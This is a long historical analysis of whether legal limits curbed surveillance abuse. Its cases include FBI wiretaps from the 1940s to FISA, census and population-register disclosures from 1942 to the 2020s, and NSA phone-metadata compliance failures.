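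Between 1969 and 1971 the Nixon administration had the FBI tap 17 officials and journalists to find out who was leaking secrets. The taps identified no leaker. President Nixon privately called the results "gobs and gobs of material: gossip and bull". The FBI tapped one target, Morton Halperin, for 21 months, continuing after he left the National Security Council staff and became an adviser to Senator Edmund Muskie, a leading Democratic candidate for president. In May 1970 the FBI began sending its summaries of the calls to Nixon's political adviser instead of his national security adviser. When White House staff learned from one summary that a former defense secretary planned an article against Nixon's Vietnam policy, they began to plan a response.

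Two of the biggest categories of targets were black organizations, from the Nation of Islam to the Black Panthers, and antiwar groups. When the FBI requested a tap on the organizers of a 1969 march on Washington, it cited the expected size of the crowd as the reason for concern and did not claim that the organizers planned violence. Through a tap on a student group in 1970, the bureau identified 1,428 people who belonged to the group or had been in touch with it. The bureau also targeted the Ku Klux Klan, in one case because a member was a suspect in the bombing of a black church in Birmingham, Alabama.

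Nearly all of this abuse was institutional. As with car pursuits, the labor and access a tap required probably deterred agents with private motives. But the committee was investigating intelligence operations, so it might not have found abuse of that kind.

### Warrants and courts, 1967 to 1978

The Supreme Court abandoned *Olmstead* in 1967 in *Katz v. United States*, a case about a microphone on the outside of a public phone booth. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects conversations, so officials would need a warrant to listen. It did not decide whether they would need one in national security cases.

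Congress set the procedure for wiretaps in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. A judge must find probable cause of a crime, and an order lasts 30 days unless the judge extends it. The court normally notifies the people named in the order within 90 days after the tap ends. Officials who tap without authority commit a crime. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must report to Congress each year on the number and nature of the taps.

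But the 1968 act said that it did not limit the president's constitutional power to protect the country against foreign attack or violent overthrow. Ramsey Clark, then the attorney general, supported an amendment to remove the part about domestic threats, and the Justice Department warned that officials could easily abuse such a vague idea. The Senate rejected the amendment. Nixon's attorney general, John Mitchell, then used the exception to approve taps on the march organizers, among others.

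On June 19, 1972, the Supreme Court ended the exception for domestic groups in *United States v. United States District Court*, usually called *Keith* after the trial judge. The Court required a judge's approval for taps on domestic groups with no foreign connection, and again left open whether taps on foreign agents needed it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covered most of the wiretapping that was still unregulated. It created a court of seven federal judges to approve intelligence taps inside the United States. To target an American, the government must show that the person is involved in spying, sabotage or terrorism for a foreign power. The Senate passed its version 95 to 1, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress*.

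### Did abuse follow the statute?

Abuse clearly did not fall in the first three decades after section 605 was enacted. The section was in force throughout the war, when tapping reached its peak, and throughout the surveillance of King. In *Intelligence Activities*, another volume of its report, the Church Committee also found plain violations of the section, including the NSA's collection of millions of Americans' telegrams. This contradicts the prediction that abuse falls after the first firm rule, unless section 605 does not count as firm.

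Orders from the FBI's superiors had more effect. In February 1952 Attorney General J. Howard McGrath refused to authorize any microphone that required trespassing, and Hoover, the FBI's director, told his staff that he would not approve them either. The number of microphones fell from 75 in 1951 to 52 in 1953. After Attorney General Herbert Brownell reversed the policy in May 1954, it rose to 99 that year and 102 in 1955. Congress did not change the law in those years, and no new kind of microphone appeared that could explain the swing.

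The drop in FBI microphones was even larger, from 106 in 1964 to 10 in 1966, after Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach began requiring his own approval for them in March 1965. Hoover may also have been reacting to a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long, which was investigating government snooping. To avoid its attention, he cut the number of security taps in operation from 76 to 38.

An FBI official briefed Long for 90 minutes and offered to write a press statement in which the senator would say he was satisfied. Long agreed. In its draft, the FBI described "exhaustive research" into its methods, although there is no sign that anybody on the subcommittee had read the bureau's wiretap files. In an internal memo, the FBI described the threat from the subcommittee as "neutralized". Still, the prospect of outside scrutiny had halved the number of taps, which fits the view that the risk of detection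 matters.

Both the attorney general's rules and Hoover's sometimes failed. After the 1965 change, agents planted at least three microphones in King's hotel rooms without telling the attorney general beforehand. At least ten of the taps on suspected leakers between 1960 and 1972 began without the written approval the rules required.

*Keith* is the best evidence that law can stop abuse. The FBI shut down taps on domestic targets on the day of the decision. We know this because an FBI official explained in writing that one tap, on a Navy clerk named Charles Radford, stayed on until the next day while the bureau waited for the White House to decide. By November 1975 the FBI had no American under warrantless surveillance. The total number of taps rose from 101 in 1971 to 190 in 1974, but the additional targets were foreign, so the rise does not mean that *Keith* failed.

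### Why the ban failed and warrants did better

One reason is that the two rules treated evidence differently. After the *Nardone* rulings, prosecutors could not use a tap in court, however careful the FBI had been. The bureau therefore gained nothing by asking a judge for approval, and had good reason to use taps for intelligence, where no trial would follow. Under Title III, agents who get a warrant can use the recordings, and those who don't may lose the case. Excluding evidence discouraged illegal taps much better once agents had a legal way to tap.

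The ban also went unenforced, because only the Justice Department could prosecute FBI agents under section 605, and the department had approved the taps itself. Officials disliked the idea of involving outsiders. Hoover warned in 1941 that requiring warrants would arouse the "Sherlock Holmes complex" in people at the courts, who would whisper about the cases. Brownell had a similar concern about clerks and stenographers.

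Secrecy also protected the agents from lawsuits. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) sued the FBI in 1976, after learning of the surveillance. SCLC's *Plaintiffs' Response in Opposition to the United States' Motion to Unseal Tapes* (2025) recounts that a judge dismissed its claim for damages in January 1977 because the deadline for suing had passed. Title III's notice requirement makes it much harder for the government to keep surveillance secret until that deadline passes.

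Between 1968 and 1972, the same agency used much the same equipment to wiretap under two systems, Title III warrants and the national security exception. Figures published by the U.S. House of Representatives show 33 federal criminal wiretaps in 1969 and 285 in 1971, all under Title III. Yet the famous scandals of those years, such as the 17 taps on officials and journalists, came through the national security exception. This is the strongest evidence for the warrant system, but it is weaker than it looks. The committee's wiretap report dealt only with surveillance without a warrant, so it would not have included abuses that a judge had unknowingly approved.

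Warrants did not reduce surveillance. TRAC's *Surveillance Warrants* lists 81 federal criminal wiretaps in 1980 and 601 in 1999, while FISA warrants rose from 319 to 886. Legal certainty may have encouraged some of the increase. A senior FBI official told the Senate that satisfaction with FISA might "stimulate more requests", though he attributed the increase to more cautious foreign spies and bigger budgets.

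Wiretapping in criminal investigations has since declined. State and federal judges authorized 4,148 wiretaps in 2015 and 1,735 in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Drugs were the most serious offense in about half of the 2025 wiretaps. Investigators encountered encryption in 296 federal wiretaps and could not get past it in 269 of them.

The annual reports let outsiders follow these trends without waiting for a scandal, but they have gaps. For 329 of the 2025 wiretaps, a judge reported the order but the prosecutor had not supplied the matching data. Some prosecutors delay their reports to protect continuing investigations. A single agency can also distort the trend. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, mainly because the agency had cleared a backlog in 2024. The reports cover costs, arrests and convictions,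 but readers can learn little from these about whether anyone misused a recording.

### Other explanations for the decline

In 1972, Hoover died on May 2, burglars working for Nixon's campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate building on June 17, and the Court decided *Keith* two days later. Any of these events could in principle explain why abuse fell afterwards.

Hoover's death is the least convincing explanation. He directed the campaign against King, but from at least the early 1960s he also limited the number of warrantless taps and microphones in use at one time, at first to about 80. In 1970 he opposed a White House plan to expand them. After he died, the limit disappeared and foreign surveillance grew. His successors might have used the extra capacity against Americans too if the *Keith* ruling had not prevented it.

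The FBI disconnected its domestic taps on June 19, two days after the Watergate burglary and before it became a scandal, so Watergate can't explain that decision. It probably does explain much of what came later, since without it there might have been no Church Committee and perhaps no FISA. Attorney General Levi had already stopped targeting Americans without a warrant by the time Congress passed the act. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1984) credits FISA with ending a "virtual moratorium" on surveillance of Americans. The abuse had therefore ended before FISA, which at most kept a later administration from resuming it.

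Fear of lawsuits also mattered. An NSA official told the same Senate committee that before FISA, the prospect of officials "being sued in their private capacity was growing apace". Phone companies worried about their own liability. This is a legal explanation, but it depends on the courts and the risk to officials' own money more than on the wording of any one statute.

The number of agents needed to listen to wiretaps explains the scale of wiretapping better than its changes over time. Needing two agents per tap was a heavy burden in both 1945 and 1971, yet the FBI ran five times as many taps in 1945. The burden also did not protect the NAACP or, later, King. The political explanation accounts for this better than the engineering one.

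The last possibility is that abuse continued after 1978 and outsiders stopped hearing about it. The government generally has to tell a FISA target only if it wants to use the results in a legal proceeding. The Senate committee took its testimony on the act in closed hearings and put part of its findings in a classified report. Its members did examine actual applications, which is more than Long's subcommittee ever did, and they concluded that the review process worked well. But nobody has opened the FISA court's early files in the way that the Church Committee opened the FBI's, so the two periods are not really comparable. (The government's warrantless collection after 2001 shows that a statute could again be bypassed.)

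### What the files leave out

The Church Committee could find only what the FBI had written down and kept. It searched mainly through a central index of people agents had overheard, which the bureau created in 1966 after prosecutors complained that secret taps were ruining their cases. The index went back only to 1960, and several known surveillances of King were missing from it. The FBI admitted that agents might have destroyed some of the older logs. It made no index entries for the 17 taps on officials and journalists, and those files stayed in a White House safe until the acting FBI director recovered them in May 1973.

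The yearly totals show that the FBI tapped far more in the 1940s than in the 1960s, but the committee's detailed cases come mostly from 1960 to 1972, so the 1960s may look worse partly because the records are better. It is unknown how many of the 519 taps in 1945 were abusive. Local police are also almost absent from these records, although they used the same methods. In a 1954 case, the Supreme Court condemned city officers in California for hiding a microphone in a bedroom to investigate gambling.

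The logs are also a poor record of the people in them. The agents who wrote them had to find something to report every day, and in King's case their superiors wanted to discredit him. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) made this argument in 2025, when the Trump administration asked a court to unseal the King recordings and transcripts early. The court had ordered the National Archives in 1977 to keep them closed for 50 years. The administration published more than 240,000 pages of FBI records on King in July 2025, over his family's objections, according to WHYY's *Trump administration releases FBI records on Martin Luther King Jr*. But on November 18 the court refused to unseal the surveillance files early, the New Journal and Guide reported. SCLC calculates that the seal expires on October 26, 2027.

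## Archives on census data and population registers

Census takers, unlike wiretappers, ask for information openly and usually promise to keep the answers confidential. Misusing the records afterward takes far less labor than listening to phone calls, so most of the protection has to come from the promise and the people responsible for keeping it. Census archives therefore show how well a legal limit on how data may be used holds when other officials badly want the data.

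### From a proclamation to a statute

American businesses got a legal promise of census confidentiality before households did. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) traces that promise to a 1909 statute that closed companies' census returns to regulators. Individuals had only a proclamation by President William Howard Taft that no person could "be harmed in any way" by answering. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation lacked the force of law, and they used answers from the 1910 census to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In 1922 the census director admitted that his bureau regularly gave children's ages to the tax authorities to help them tax businesses that employed child labor.

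Congress extended the legal promise of confidentiality to individuals in 1929. The law allowed only sworn census employees to examine a person's answers and barred anyone from using the information against the people it described.

The statute protecting census records held for about twelve years. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, cite an April 1940 memo in which FBI director J. Edgar Hoover complained of the Census Bureau's "absolute refusals" to give him information on people under investigation, including one Japanese American. The ban on wiretapping did little to stop Hoover's agents in the same period. The census statute was probably more effective because the Justice Department interpreted the wiretapping ban for itself, while the census records belonged to a different department, whose officials feared that people would stop answering the census.

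In late 1939 the Justice Department and the military intelligence agencies proposed giving themselves access to individual census answers. The census director, William Austin, opposed the plan, and the administration dropped it in early 1940 because it might have reduced responses to that year's census and looked bad before an election.

### How the Census Bureau undid its own rule

Austin had to retire in early 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, began working within days to loosen the rule Austin had defended. A bill Capt supported passed the Senate that year but stalled in the House. Four days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, he asked for an executive order to get around the statute. When that failed, he arranged for an amendment to a war powers bill.

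The amendment became section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, approved on March 27, 1942. It let the secretary of commerce give individual records to other agencies for use in conducting the war. Lawmakers knew whom this would affect. The *New York Times* had reported in February that officials wanted the data for "mopping up" Japanese residents who had avoided removal from the coast.

The bureau was helping the army in other ways before the repeal. The 1940 census had recorded race, so staff could count the people of "Japanese race" in each small area. In January 1942, when an advisory committee discussed giving such counts to military intelligence, Capt said that the law protected information about individuals, but that if the defense authorities wanted names, he would give them "further means of checking individuals". Six days before the act took effect, he telegraphed Calvert Dedrick,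 the bureau statistician working with the army, telling him to act without being "hampered by old Bureau habits".

Block-by-block counts showed officials which neighborhoods in seven states had Japanese American residents, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*. The army used these counts when it removed people from their homes. The bureau treated the counts as lawful because they contained no names. But the 1929 statute also barred any use to people's detriment, and forced removal is surely a detriment, so the counts the bureau released before the repeal may have been illegal.

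Anderson and Seltzer use the term "meso data" for counts covering areas small enough that somebody can use the figures to find a vulnerable group. Meso data fall between macro data, which are totals for a country or a large region, and micro data, which are the records of individuals. Confidentiality laws usually protect only micro data.

### The request for names

On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Secret Service, part of his department, cited the president's safety. In March 1942, a Japanese American man on a train to an internment camp had allegedly told a passenger that they should have the "guts" to kill Roosevelt. By the time of the request, 17 months later, the man was in a hospital with schizophrenia. The Census Bureau supplied the list within seven days.

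The disclosure was legal, as the researchers who exposed it acknowledge, according to Fordham University's account of their work. It was still abuse in the sense used here, because residents had answered a statistical survey under a promise of confidentiality, and the government used their answers to locate them by ancestry.

The statistician William Seltzer takes the speed of the reply as a sign that such requests were routine, which is plausible but unproven. He and the historian Margo Anderson found references to five later requests from law enforcement or surveillance agencies, none of which concerned Japanese Americans. They found no sign that the bureau had released Japanese Americans' names in other parts of the country. In 2007 they were still trying to establish whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list.

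The political explanation fits this case better than it fits the wiretapping cases. The punch cards and the statute were the same in 1940, when the bureau refused, and in early 1942, when its director was eager to help. In between, the United States had entered the war and the bureau had changed directors. Even then, the threat did not determine the policy. Hoover, who had wanted the census records, argued that the security case for mass removal "had not been made". A federal commission concluded in the 1980s that the causes of the removal were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

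### Sixty years of denial

For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never given names to other agencies. In 2000 its director, Kenneth Prewitt, apologized for the neighborhood counts after Anderson and Seltzer had written about them, but he still believed that the Bureau had shared no names. He later said that the available evidence "and Bureau lore" had suggested this.

The Census Bureau had no file on the 1943 disclosure. Section 1402 gave the secretary of commerce the power to release records, so Anderson and Seltzer searched the papers of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. They found copies of Morgenthau's memo and of the bureau's replies, initialed "JC". When they presented the documents in March 2007, Prewitt called the evidence convincing.

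Records of these disclosures probably survived because the statute required a second office to approve each release. If an official had simply handed the Secret Service a list, there might be no record of it. Anderson and Seltzer warn that the evidence is scattered across many archives, not all of which they have searched, so the known disclosures are a minimum.

### Three countries under German occupation

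The American list covered one metropolitan area, and nobody has shown what became of the people on it. In western Europe the Germans used population records to help find Jews for deportation to death camps. The Netherlands, Belgium and France differed greatly in the records they had when the war began and in the losses their Jewish populations suffered. The percentages below follow a comparison of the three countries by the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller.

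| Country | Records before the occupation | How the occupiers obtained lists of Jews | Share of Jews killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A card for every resident, with address and religion | Compulsory registration in 1941, which officials could check against the cards | About 75% |
| Belgium | Municipal registers with addresses but not religion | Compulsory registration from late 1940, plus police files on foreigners | About 40% |
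| France | No national register, and no census question on religion since 1872 | Compulsory registration, first in the occupied zone in 1940 and then nationally in 1941 | About 25% |

Jacobus Lentz, a civil servant, designed the Dutch system and took great pride in it. Each resident had a card, which was sent to the new municipality when they moved so that the address stayed current. Lentz also designed an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register, and about 160,000 people did. Many must have assumed that their register card would identify them even if they did not comply. That year Amsterdam's statistical office produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews, meso data at least as precise as the American block counts.

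French officials had no earlier register to work from, which delayed the persecution but did not prevent it. Registration soon gave the Paris police a card index of about 150,000 people. Even with this good list, the police caught fewer than half their targets in the mass arrests of July 1942. They drew some 27,000 cards but caught only about 13,000 people, in part because sympathetic officers and others had leaked warnings.

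### How much did the Dutch register explain?

The ranking of death rates matches the ranking of registers, which has made the Netherlands a standard warning about population data. But three countries are too few for a statistical test, and they differed in other ways. German civilian officials and the SS controlled the occupied Netherlands, while the German army governed Belgium and northern France. The French government helped to deport foreign Jews but became reluctant to hand over French citizens. France was also larger and had an unoccupied zone until November 1942. Griffioen and Zeller emphasize how freely the German police could run the deportations in the Netherlands, where trains left with few interruptions.

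Marnix Croes, in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006), finds that survival rates differed considerably between places in the Netherlands, although all of them used the same registration system. He considers many of the usual explanations inadequate and points to how ferociously the German security police hunted people in hiding. Deportation rates also varied within Belgium. The Germans deported about two-thirds of the Jews in Antwerp, where the local police helped with the arrests, but little more than a third in Brussels.

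These local differences show that the register alone did not determine who died. Because it was the same everywhere in the country, it cannot explain differences between towns, but it could still have raised the death rate in all of them. A Jewish family in a Dutch town with lazy police might have been more likely to survive than one in a town with zealous police, and both might have had a better chance if their town halls had never recorded their religion. Croes's evidence cannot settle whether recording religion had that effect. The register probably made the early deportations faster and more complete, when most people were still at their recorded addresses. It helped the police less once people had gone into hiding.

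### Sabotage

Members of the resistance evidently believed the records mattered enough to risk their lives destroying them. On March 27, 1943, a group that included the artists Willem Arondéus and Gerrit van der Veen entered the Amsterdam population registry disguised as policemen. They sedated the guards, piled up the files and set off explosives. Sympathetic firefighters then soaked the remaining cards with more water than the fire required. The attack destroyed only about 15 percent of the records, and the Germans executed twelve people for it.

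Duplicate copies were the main obstacle to destroying registers. Belgian partisans burned a card index of Jews in Brussels in July 1942, but the German police had their own. In the Netherlands, a villa in The Hague held duplicates of the identity card records until British aircraft bombed it in April 1944 at the resistance's request, killing dozens of civil servants. By then the Germans had carried out most of their deportations of Dutch Jews.

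René Carmille, who ran the French statistical service and its punch-card machines, worked secretly for the resistance and died in the Dachau concentration camp in 1945. His service was slow to process data on Jews. Popular accounts credit him with sabotage, but historians disagree about how much of the delay was deliberate. The Paris police also had a paper index, which did not depend on his machines.

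Carmille could slow the work from inside the office, while the attackers in Amsterdam reached the registry eight months after the deportations began. Both had a harder task than the French officials of the 1870s, who only had to stop asking about religion.

### Safeguards after the war

American lawmakers restored the confidentiality of census answers in 1947, and in 1954 the rule became part of Title 13 of the US Code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, the main protections are sections 9 and 214, and access to confidential records is generally limited to staff of the Census Bureau and the Commerce Department. Section 214 makes wrongful disclosure a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The historian Anderson points out that Congress removed most of the language authorizing the release of individual answers only in 1976.

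Title 13 is still an ordinary statute, so Congress could suspend it as it suspended the 1929 rule. Congress did something similar soon after September 11, 2001, when section 508 of the Patriot Act gave investigators access to individual records from federal education surveys.

An ordinary majority in West Germany's parliament could not remove the country's limit on the use of census data. Parliament had planned a census for April 1983 in which municipalities could use the answers to correct their registers of residents and pass some data to other authorities. Under the census act, nobody was allowed to use the corrections against the person concerned, and the American statute of 1929 had included a similar protection. After widespread protest and more than a thousand complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court halted the census, and it gave its judgment on December 15.

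The judges accepted the census and nearly all of its questions but struck down the data transfers. From the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality, they derived a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people can in principle decide who uses their data and for what. The state may override this right only through a clear statute with a specific purpose. The court reasoned that no piece of data was trivial any longer, because computers let officials link any fact to others. It also required a strict separation between statistics and administration. The census finally took place in 1987, without the transfers and with a boycott movement still active.

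Neither Title 13 nor the old detriment clause stopped the Census Bureau from producing tables on Arab Americans. Clemetson (2004) described two of them in the *New York Times* article *Homeland Security Given Data on Arab-Americans*. The first, from August 2002, listed cities with at least 1,000 Arab American residents. The second, from December 2003, gave numbers by zip code and country of origin. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, had obtained the documents through a freedom of information request.

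Officials said they needed the figures to choose the languages for airport signs, a reason Anderson and Seltzer call "patently absurd". The bureau replied that the information was already public. That was a good legal defense, but in making it the bureau conceded the researchers' point about meso data. Nobody has shown that the Department of Homeland Security used the tables against anyone. The bureau later began reviewing such requests more strictly. The one clear improvement over the 1943 case was that outsiders learned of the tables within two years.

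### Adding noise to the 2020 census

Published tables can also expose individuals. If a block has one resident aged 81, a table of ages by race reveals that person's race. With enough tables, a computer can work backward to a list of people who fit all of them. Census Bureau researchers tried this on the 2010 census and produced records that exactly matched the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46 percent of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that random guessing would have produced many of the matches.

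For 2020 the bureau adopted differential privacy, a method of adding random errors to the counts. It limits how much any one person's presence can change what the bureau is likely to publish. Take two versions of a census, D and D′, which differ in a single person. For any possible publication,

P(publication | D) ≤ e^ε × P(publication | D′)

where ε is a number that the bureau chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy and less accurate tables.

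Suppose a block has either one Japanese American resident or none, and ε is 0.69, so e^ε is 2. The computer publishes the true count with probability 1/3, a count one too high with probability 1/6, and a count one too low with probability 1/6. The probability halves with each further step away from the true count.

| Published count | Probability if the true count is 0 | Probability if the true count is 1 |
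|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

In every row one probability is exactly twice the other. An investigator who thought there was a 10 percent chance that such a person lived on the block, and who then saw a published count of 1, should raise the estimate to about 18 percent. An exact table would have raised it to 100 percent. (The bureau adjusts its real tables so that no count is negative.)

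If the block instead has 60 Japanese American residents, the same noise will leave the published figure between 56 and 64 about 96 percent of the time. An error that small would hardly affect an army's plans for a removal. Differential privacy protects individuals from being singled out, but it deliberately preserves the facts about groups that made the 1942 tables useful.

The real protection in 2020 was also looser than in this example. The bureau set a total ε of 17.14 for the main population tables, which corresponds to a factor of about 28 million. It divided that total among many counts, so most single figures are better protected than the total suggests. More importantly, the noise affects only what the bureau publishes. The original answers remain in its computers, with names and addresses, and a new law like section 1402 could allow their disclosure.

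### Tax, health and voter records since 2025

Since 2025, the Trump administration has tested purpose limits on a much larger scale by combining federal records for immigration enforcement and voter checks. It has mostly used data that people gave the government to pay taxes or receive benefits. Census answers are less useful for such uses, as Prewitt noted in 2007, because companies hold more detailed data, some of which agencies can buy.

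A strong statute covered tax records. After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of taxpayers' information, Congress barred the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing it with other agencies except under strict conditions. For example, an agency asking for a taxpayer's address must include an address in its request. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) concerning as many as 1.28 million people, and that it disclosed 47,289 records.

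The IRS's software was supposed to enforce the address condition, but it checked only whether ICE had typed five or nine digits into the address field. Law & Crime quotes the appeals court as saying that "any random five or nine digits" would do, with no street, city or state. The check therefore enforced almost none of the legal limit. A clerk reading requests one at a time would presumably have noticed the incomplete addresses.

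Judges reacted to this in stages:

- In November 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) blocked the policy.
- In February 2026 a different group of plaintiffs lost. Writing for the appeals court, Edwards (2026) held that the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses on a valid request, and that the agencies' written agreement was only a nonbinding statement of policy.
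- Two days later the judge in the first case said that the IRS had broken the law about 42,000 times, as Farrell (2026), in *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says*, reported.
- On September 8, 2026, the appeals court upheld the block. Judge Cornelia Pillard answered the complaint that it hindered law enforcement by calling that "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

The February and September rulings are compatible, since one concerned the agreement and the other concerned what the IRS actually did. A separate appeal is before the First Circuit. At an October hearing, the judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

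The tax statute did not prevent the disclosures, but it helped end them sooner. Outsiders did not learn of the 1943 list for 64 years, while nonprofits and unions got the IRS policy blocked within months. They succeeded because journalists had reported the plan and a law was still in force for them to cite. The Treasury's inspector general for tax did not report until June 2026 that the deal lacked required safeguards, and by then ICE had already held the addresses for most of a year.

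A partial limit on sharing health records has proved hard to enforce. An agreement with the agency that runs Medicaid, the health insurance program for low-income people, would have given ICE the personal data of nearly 80 million patients, Fortune (2026) reported. In December 2025 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, allowed the agencies to share only certain details. The next month Medicaid officials improperly sent ICE data on millions of people, and ICE passed it to Palantir, a data analysis company, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Palantir operates an app that shows agents the addresses of people they may deport. The company told NPR that it had purged the dataset. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that Chhabria has since ordered the two sides to agree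 on what his injunction covers, because he was unsure how it applied to immigrants who came to the country as children and have temporary protection.

The third dispute concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security database for checking the immigration status of people who apply for public benefits. The administration added Social Security and other data on American citizens and let states check voters in bulk. On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expansion. She found that the department lacked authority for it and had violated the Privacy Act and other statutes, according to Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid*. In its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), the government argued that no law stops it from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship. Sooknanan answered in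 July that the department had acknowledged in its own records that the new system did not comply with the Privacy Act (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026).

The appeals court left her order in place, but the Supreme Court suspended it on September 25. The majority wrote that the order kept the government from using "the program it believes is best suited to the task", according to IANS's *US top court revives voter database* (2026). The majority added that federal law already restricts large changes to voter rolls shortly before an election. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by two colleagues, dissented, warning that errors in mass searches could deprive naturalized citizens of their votes. Under the Supreme Court's order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the suspension lasts until the appeals are over, and the department may run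 the expanded system in the meantime. The suspension is not a ruling on whether the database is legal.

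## Compliance records of American phone-record and foreign intelligence programs

People affected by a secret intelligence program can rarely challenge it in court, unlike the taxpayers who challenged the IRS. Most of what outsiders know about rule-breaking in these programs comes from the agencies' own reports to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that FISA set up in 1978. The government later publishes some of the court's opinions, with passages blacked out. Officials write the reports soon after finding a problem, so the reports are more current than the files the Church Committee obtained from the FBI. But they cover only rule violations that somebody noticed.

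### From warrantless collection to court orders

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect, without court orders, the content of international calls and emails with one end in the United States, as well as bulk metadata on Americans' phone calls and internet use. The administration argued that the president's wartime powers overrode FISA, much as earlier administrations had used legal arguments to avoid section 605.

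The NSA had a more protective design available. In the late 1990s, a small team there built ThinThread, a prototype that sorted communications and mapped who was in touch with whom. It encrypted Americans' identifying details, so analysts saw only patterns until they had enough evidence to request decryption, and it logged what each analyst did. The *Baltimore Sun* reported in 2006 that after the September 11 attacks the NSA had kept the part that analyzed phone records but dropped the encryption and the logging.

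The newspaper relied on unnamed intelligence officials, and several of ThinThread's developers had fallen out with the agency. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director at the time, said the system could not handle enough data. Nobody ran it at full scale, so it is unknown whether the protections would have worked. But no rule required them, and the agency could drop them without outside approval.

The program came under the court's supervision in stages. In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify part of it as lawful and prepared to resign. The court approved bulk collection of internet metadata that July, and of phone records in May 2006, five months after the *New York Times* exposed the warrantless wiretapping. For the phone records it relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court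 accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The NSA received nearly the same records as before, but now had to follow conditions on searching them.

### How a search spread

Every day, large phone companies sent the NSA records of their customers' calls. Each record listed the two numbers, the time, the duration and some technical identifiers, but not names or anything the callers said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

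An analyst could start a search only from a "seed", a number that a designated official had linked to particular terrorist groups by "reasonable, articulable suspicion". The software then listed every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third). If each phone has n contacts and nobody's contacts overlap, three hops reach n + n² + n³ numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, used 75 contacts per phone as its example in a 2014 report.

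| Hop | New numbers | Total reached |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 = 5,625 | 5,700 |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 | 427,575 |

Real contacts overlap, since friends tend to call the same people. If only half the contacts at the second and third hops are new, the total from one suspicious number drops to about 108,000 people, still the population of a fair-sized city. Dropping the third hop reduces the total far more than any assumption about overlap, by almost 99 percent.

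The NSA used about 300 phone numbers as starting points ("seeds") for searches in 2012. If the results had not overlapped, they would have covered some 128 million numbers. The results went into a separate database, the "corporate store", which analysts could search without showing suspicion of anyone, so the suspicion rule protected people well only until their numbers appeared in search results.

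### The alert list

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts. Each day a program compared the incoming call records with the list and notified an analyst of any match. On January 15, 2009, the list contained 17,835 numbers. Officials had approved 1,935 of them under the suspicion standard, but not the other 15,900, or 89 percent.

Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem that month. The NSA had been telling the court that the numbers on the list met the standard. The agency said its staff had read the rule, which covered access to "archived" data, as applying only to records already in the database and not to those still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton did not find this explanation credible. In March 2009 he wrote that the NSA had violated the court's privacy rules "so frequently and systemically" that this part of the system had never worked.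 For the next six months the agency generally needed the court's approval for each seed.

The violation exposed fewer people than the 15,900 figure suggests, because analysts were supposed to get a number approved before following its contacts. Calling it abuse is also doubtful, since the list served the program's stated purpose of finding terrorists. But it is quite damaging evidence about oversight, because the judges had renewed the program every few months for over two years based on a false description. They could not inspect the system, and the NSA later admitted that no one there had understood all of it. The agency had built the alert list for the warrantless program and fitted the court's rules to it afterwards.

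In February 2009 the NSA fixed the problem by installing software that blocked any search from an unapproved number. A court order had set this limit and lawyers had found the violation, but the software kept analysts from breaking the rule by mistake, which training had failed to do.

### Insider misuse at the NSA

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, gave Senator Charles Grassley a list of 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's interception systems. Many involved partners or former partners. In 2005, on his first day with access, a man searched for six email addresses belonging to an American ex-girlfriend, and a check of the logs revealed the searches four days later. A woman who suspected her husband of an affair looked up a foreign number from his phone, then reported herself. Another employee listened to foreign women's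 calls for about five years, until one of them told investigators that she suspected him.

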